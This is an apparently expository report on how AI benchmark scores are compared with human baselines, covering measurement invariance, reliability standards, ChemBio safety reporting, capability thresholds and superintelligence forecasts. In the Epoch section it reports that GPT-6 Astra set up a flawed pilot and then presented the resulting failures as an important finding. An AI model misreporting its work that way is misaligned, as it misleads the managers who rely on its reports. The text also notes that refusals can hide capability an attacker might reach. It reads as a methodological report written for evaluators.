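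Students and chatbots had similar averages over the 22 questions, about 71% and 76%, but their scores on some individual questions differed widely. On a question about whether mass changes in a reaction, 98% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 48% of the students'. On one about gas volumes, where a phrase in the question implied how to solve it, students got 78% right and chatbots 37%. The method flagged ten of the 22 questions. As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. One of the ten questions was still flagged repeatedly, so they advise against trusting the method on questions that, like that one, are only weakly related to the rest of the test.

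*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove the items that work differently in the two groups. This is sensible when an item contains an irrelevant obstacle, such as difficult English in a mathematics test. But removing the ten flagged chemistry questions would increase the chatbots' lead from 5 points to 12, with averages of about 73% for students and 85% for chatbots. It would also exclude some questions that required reading diagrams, which is part of chemistry.

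The check also assumes that the remaining questions measure one ability in both groups, and Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. In *CogBattery*, scores on one pair of tasks correlated at 0.44 among models but only 0.06 among people. Models that scored high on one of those tasks tended to score high on the other, a pattern almost absent among people.

Researchers disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. *GYROval* cites some who consider the strict requirement excessive and others who show that ignoring it distorts results. It also reports that a widely used index of human values fails the requirement between countries, so demanding it of every comparison would also rule out many comparisons between people.

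Researchers can often narrow the claim instead. They need invariance to infer that chatbots "understand chemistry" slightly better than students do, but not to say that the chatbots answered 5% more of these chemistry questions correctly, or to decide who should do a job that consists of such questions. If the invariance check fails, researchers should drop items only for a reason related to the ability being tested, report the gap separately for each kind of question, and avoid the broader inference.

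### Right once or right every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a system succeeds reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Under the strictest standard, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

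The top five models got 96–98% right on single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% under the strict standard, which requires a model to get a whole family of tasks right every time. A customer who needs 95% accuracy on each task could use any of the five, but one who needs 90% under the strict standard would have to reject most of them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra got 97.8% on single attempts. If its errors were spread at random, its strict score would be only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The actual strict score is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Concentrated errors can be easier to manage, because a firm that knows its model miscounts objects can give the counting to a person.

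On like-for-like figures, the top models scored 5 to 7 points higher than the human raters. The raters' 90.8% average was for a single attempt, so comparing it with the models' 85.8% would wrongly suggest that people are more reliable. The models' lead is more impressive given how the benchmark's questions were selected. For each original question, at least one model in an earlier panel had failed at least once, and at least three of four people had answered correctly.

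Nobody has reported how people do under the strict standard, which requires all 16 answers in a family to be right (four attempts at each of four variants). Given their 90.8% accuracy on single questions, people would meet it on 21% of families (0.908¹⁶) if their errors were random, and on about 91% if they always failed the same families and made no errors on the rest. Asking people the same question four times would not show which figure is closer, because they remember their earlier answers. Researchers could instead scatter the four variants of each family through a longer test and count how often a person gets all four right, then score the models the same way, on one attempt at each variant.

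## Reporting and using "human-level" claims in forecasts and policy

A reader can judge a comparison between people and AI only if the researchers describe how they made it, and many don't. In the audit that accompanied HumanVQA, only one of 101 benchmark papers stated a time limit for the people it tested. Missing details matter most in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, because developers use the test results in them to support claims about how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs.

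### What to disclose about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a checklist for such reports. It covers benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons, and its writers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each item has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. For a human baseline, developers should disclose the following, even if someone else collected the data:

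| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number, qualifications and, for experts, their exact field | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important difference between the people's test and the model's |
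| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources, such as internet access | How the researchers motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems during the test |

The standard illustrates these items with an imaginary study. Fifteen biologists with PhDs average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. They have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI. They earn $200 an hour plus bonuses, and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question.

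A reader can use these facts to check the study. At 7.5 minutes per question, an expert can answer about 64 questions in eight hours, so a much longer test would have forced people to hurry. A reader can also use the intervals to work out how uncertain the gap is. The imaginary model scores 47.3%, plus or minus 5.2 points, and the experts' interval is plus or minus 10.3 points. The margin on the experts' 14.7-point lead is therefore √(10.3² + 5.2²), or 11.5 points, so the lead could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points.

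The baseline items do not cover exposure. A developer could follow all of them without mentioning that the experts had practised on similar questions, or that the questions were in the model's training data. A good report should also include what each side had seen before the test.

If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score. Good reasons include cost, legal restrictions, danger, and earlier models that scored far above experts. One alternative is to have a panel of specialists agree in advance which scores would concern them. In the standard's example, eight specialists decide that 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning.

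Developers of less advanced models can also compare them with a stronger model, but the standard warns that small increases can add up over successive comparisons. Suppose four successive models score 40%, 48%, 56% and 64%. Each model after the first scores only eight percentage points higher than the one before, which seems reassuring, but the fourth is almost at the panel's highest level of concern.

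### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) had helped to write the standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. All three reports came out before the standard and were among the most detailed of their time, so the results show what good practice looked like, not whether companies kept a promise. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

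At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. None included an example question, a full account of how the developer elicited the model's best performance, or a statement of what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

Reporting on individual tests was patchier. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

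Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to solve problems with laboratory procedures. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave a human score. A reader of any one company's report therefore could not tell whether the gap between the model and the experts was larger than chance would produce.

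### Which mistakes exaggerate the danger

Developers often treat expert performance as a safety threshold, so a model that scores below experts counts as less worrying. Mistakes in the comparison can then cause either a false alarm or false reassurance:

| Mistake | Effect on the scores | Effect on the safety judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Participants hurry or don't care about the result | People's score is too low | Danger overstated |
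| Experts answer questions outside their field | People's score is too low | Danger overstated |
| People take a harder version than the model | People's score is too low | Danger overstated |
| Test items are in the model's training data | Model's score is too high | Danger overstated |
| Participants secretly use a model that is better than they are | People's score is too high | Danger understated |
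| The model has poor prompts, tools or too small a budget | Model's score is too low | Danger understated |
| Safeguards block answers that an attacker could still obtain | Model's score is too low | Danger understated |

The standard's imaginary model shows how much elicitation can matter. It scores 47.3% with the usual setup, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. Depending on the elicitation, the same model is well below the experts' 62% or about level with them. Some of the gain from 52.6% to 63.7% may be artificial, because an attacker might not know which of the five attempts is right.

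Refusals can hide an ability in a similar way. If a model refuses 20 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 60% of the others correctly, it scores 48% when refusals count as failures. Someone who gets past the refusals might succeed 60% of the time. Developers should therefore report the number of refusals and which safeguards were active. In TasteVal, the test of how well models choose experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data instead of a failure. When they scored everyone on the other seven tasks, the model's lead over the experts barely changed, from 2.3x to 2.25x.

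Missing a real danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, so evaluators have good reason to put extra effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. But erring on the side of caution is a poor reason to accept a careless human baseline, because the company's sales team can use the same low human score to advertise how capable the product is.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, the organisation behind it, recommends a format in which the test-taker must identify every correct answer in a list, which is much harder than picking a single answer. If a question lists five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, the expert gets the whole question right only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time.

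OpenAI used the single-answer format for o3, before SecureBio had published its recommendation. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better at this kind of work. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a clear improvement. (OpenAI's version also had slightly different questions, which may account for part of the change.)

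The formats matter even more when people and models take different ones. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the Gemini 2.5 Pro results to show how much more informative the comparison made them. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But the experts took the harder format of the virology test while Gemini took the easier one, according to a note under the chart. o3 scored 15 points lower in the harder format, so the difference in format alone could make a model appear to lead experts by that much.

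Another way to be fair to specialists is to ask them only about their own field. SecureBio did this in a related test on dangerous human pathogens. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an accuracy of 31% on that test exceeds the median score of expert biologists who answered questions tailored to their expertise. When experts answer different questions, each expert's score has to be compared with the model's score on the same questions. Suppose three experts answer different sets and score 20%, 30% and 45%, while a model scores 15%, 25% and 53% on those sets. The model's average of 31% is above the experts' median of 30%, but it scored lower than two of the three experts.

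The same report handles a different mismatch well. Its virology score covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that have no images, and the report warns readers not to treat it as a score on the full test. For the same reason, a human score on the full test would not be a suitable baseline.

### Can a comparison settle a safety threshold?

Some companies define their safety thresholds by what people can do. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded two abilities as high-risk in August 2025: automating the work of a junior AI researcher, and helping a malicious novice to develop biological or chemical weapons.

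The second threshold concerns the difference between novices who have the model and novices who don't, which takes a randomised trial to measure. A virology test compares a model with experts, so it cannot settle this threshold, however well the experts and the model are matched. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better on a core set of tasks than novices without it.

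Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same period, had matched or beaten experts on written tests. These results don't conflict, because an expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described the relevant details. A novice may miss the problem, describe the wrong details, or understand the advice and still handle the cells badly.

The trial is better evidence about novices than any written test, but it offers only limited reassurance. Suppose half of the novices had AI, and 50% of those without it succeeded at a task. The 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 16 percentage points either way, so a rise from 50% to 60% could easily go undetected. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and the trial cannot show how much current models would help.

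The junior researcher threshold is closer to an ordinary comparison between people and AI, since it is a version of claim (c), that the system can do the work. But a comparison can't show whether a system has crossed the threshold until someone decides which junior researchers and which parts of their work count. Opus 5.5 did better than experienced researchers at choosing experiments in TasteVal, where each task had a fixed goal and a clear score. A junior researcher also has to explain results to colleagues, notice when a measurement is wrong and sometimes question the goal. As worded, the threshold leaves unclear whether a model has crossed it if the model can do the work that takes up 70% of a junior researcher's hours.

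A company could make the rule testable by sampling tasks that its junior researchers did in the past few months, giving the same tasks to the model, and having reviewers judge both sets of work without knowing who did which. It might count the threshold as crossed if the reviewers accept the model's work at most 10 percentage points less often than the researchers' work. If they accept 80% of the work from both the model and the researchers, the study needs about 87 tasks to establish this with the equivalence test's usual 5% error rate. With a margin of 5 points, it needs about 350.

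The company also has to decide what happens if the result is unclear. If it must prove that the model matches its researchers before any safeguards apply, a small study will nearly always leave the model below the threshold. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the study shows that the model is clearly worse than the researchers.

### From a human baseline to a forecast

Modest uncertainty in a comparison between humans and AI can become years of uncertainty in a forecast. The AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress, the AI Futures Model, estimates when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive. One of its inputs is how quickly AI systems improve at research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Until now, forecasters had to set this input by judgement.

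Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the judgement with TasteVal's results. They compared each model's efficiency relative to the human experts with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, efficiency had doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with about 8 points in the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. They then ran the simulation 10,000 times:

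| Result of the simulation | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Chance that better research taste alone makes progress accelerate | 51% | 88% |

The median moves forward by about 19 months. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it needs several assumptions:

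- **Small tasks predict large ones.** Efficiency has to grow as fast in the leading companies' research as it does on tasks that use one GPU and give a quick, reliable score.
- **The recent trend continues.** Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points. The faster rate rests on less than a year of models.
- **The unmeasured skills keep up.** TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and this would have to improve at the same rate.
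- **The rest of the simulation is right.** The other settings still come from one forecaster.

The rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. TasteVal's best estimate supports an earlier date, but its data do not rule out Kokotajlo's setting of 8, which that estimate replaced.

The forecast also depends on the choice of measure. It uses the amount of computing a model needs to reach a given score, and on that measure models have improved sixteenfold per year since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months (about 1.8-fold per year), with no sign of acceleration. The simulation requires the first measure, but if progress depends on finding better solutions rather than reaching the same ones sooner, the faster trend will exaggerate how much research speeds up.

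As with time horizons, if every human result were off by the same proportion, each model's multiplier would change but the doubling time would not. Jaffe and Sherburn warn, though, that using experts with different skills could also change the doubling time, because the multiplier depends on the score at which experts and models match.

They also applied their rate to a model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI could keep speeding up the development of better algorithms without further help. In the model, this requires AI's effect on research to exceed 0.154 per point on the capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect at about 0.09 without counting research taste. Taste could add as much as 0.151 (ln 2/4.6), depending on how much of the research budget goes on experiments directed by AI. The full 0.151 would make progress self-sustaining under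 most of their assumptions, but only in a laboratory where AI does all the research. If a third of the budget still paid for human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more optimistic half of the assumptions. At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, taste would add at most 0.079.

### Benchmark rank and an employer's standard

Forecasters who use a general index also assume that a higher score means more useful work. Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, tested this assumption on its own jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees.

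A score of 65% does not mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the ones that make the result usable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so a manager who accepted the report would have been worse off than with no report.

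The employee standard also differs from a human baseline. Employees' first drafts may need revision too, so a model that meets 65% of the requirements is not necessarily 35 points behind a typical employee. The test also gets harder as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and the company now partly automates that work. The average score on the remaining tasks can therefore be low even when automation is making real progress.

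The next round, in November, included the two models at the top of the capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. The top two were almost tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. An employer who chose between them by index rank would have missed this large difference. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre, so they were "human-level" on that task by one of Epoch's standards but not by the other.

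OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's results don't disprove this claim, because the heading doesn't specify an industry and a research group may be stricter than most clients. But they show why a buyer should ask whose standard was used and who judged the work.

### Writing a claim that readers can check

A defensible claim names the people, what each side had seen before, the conditions, the budget and the uncertainty. One sentence can hold all of this:

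> On [test], [model, version and scaffold] scored [result] and [number and kind of people] scored [result], a difference of [size and interval]. Before the test, the model had [earlier exposure] and the people had [earlier exposure]. The test conditions were [instructions, format and tools] and [time, attempts or money].

The same details, spread over several sentences, can repair a claim that is already in circulation. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation states that the model has in effect reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unknown rules. With the details that the foundation has published, the claim becomes:

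> On 96% of the levels in one of ARC-AGI-3's two private sets of games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical first-time player who finished the level. Ten paid members of the public played each game, with up to 30 minutes each. The model used software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Without that software, its score fell from 99.9% to 62.7%. Some of the human figures may be based on only two players, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model had trained on similar games.

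The new version is stronger than "human parity" because the model did better than the typical successful player, but it is also narrower because it covers only the number of moves in one kind of game. An editor with room for one line could still write "GPT-6 Astra solves unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical successful player".
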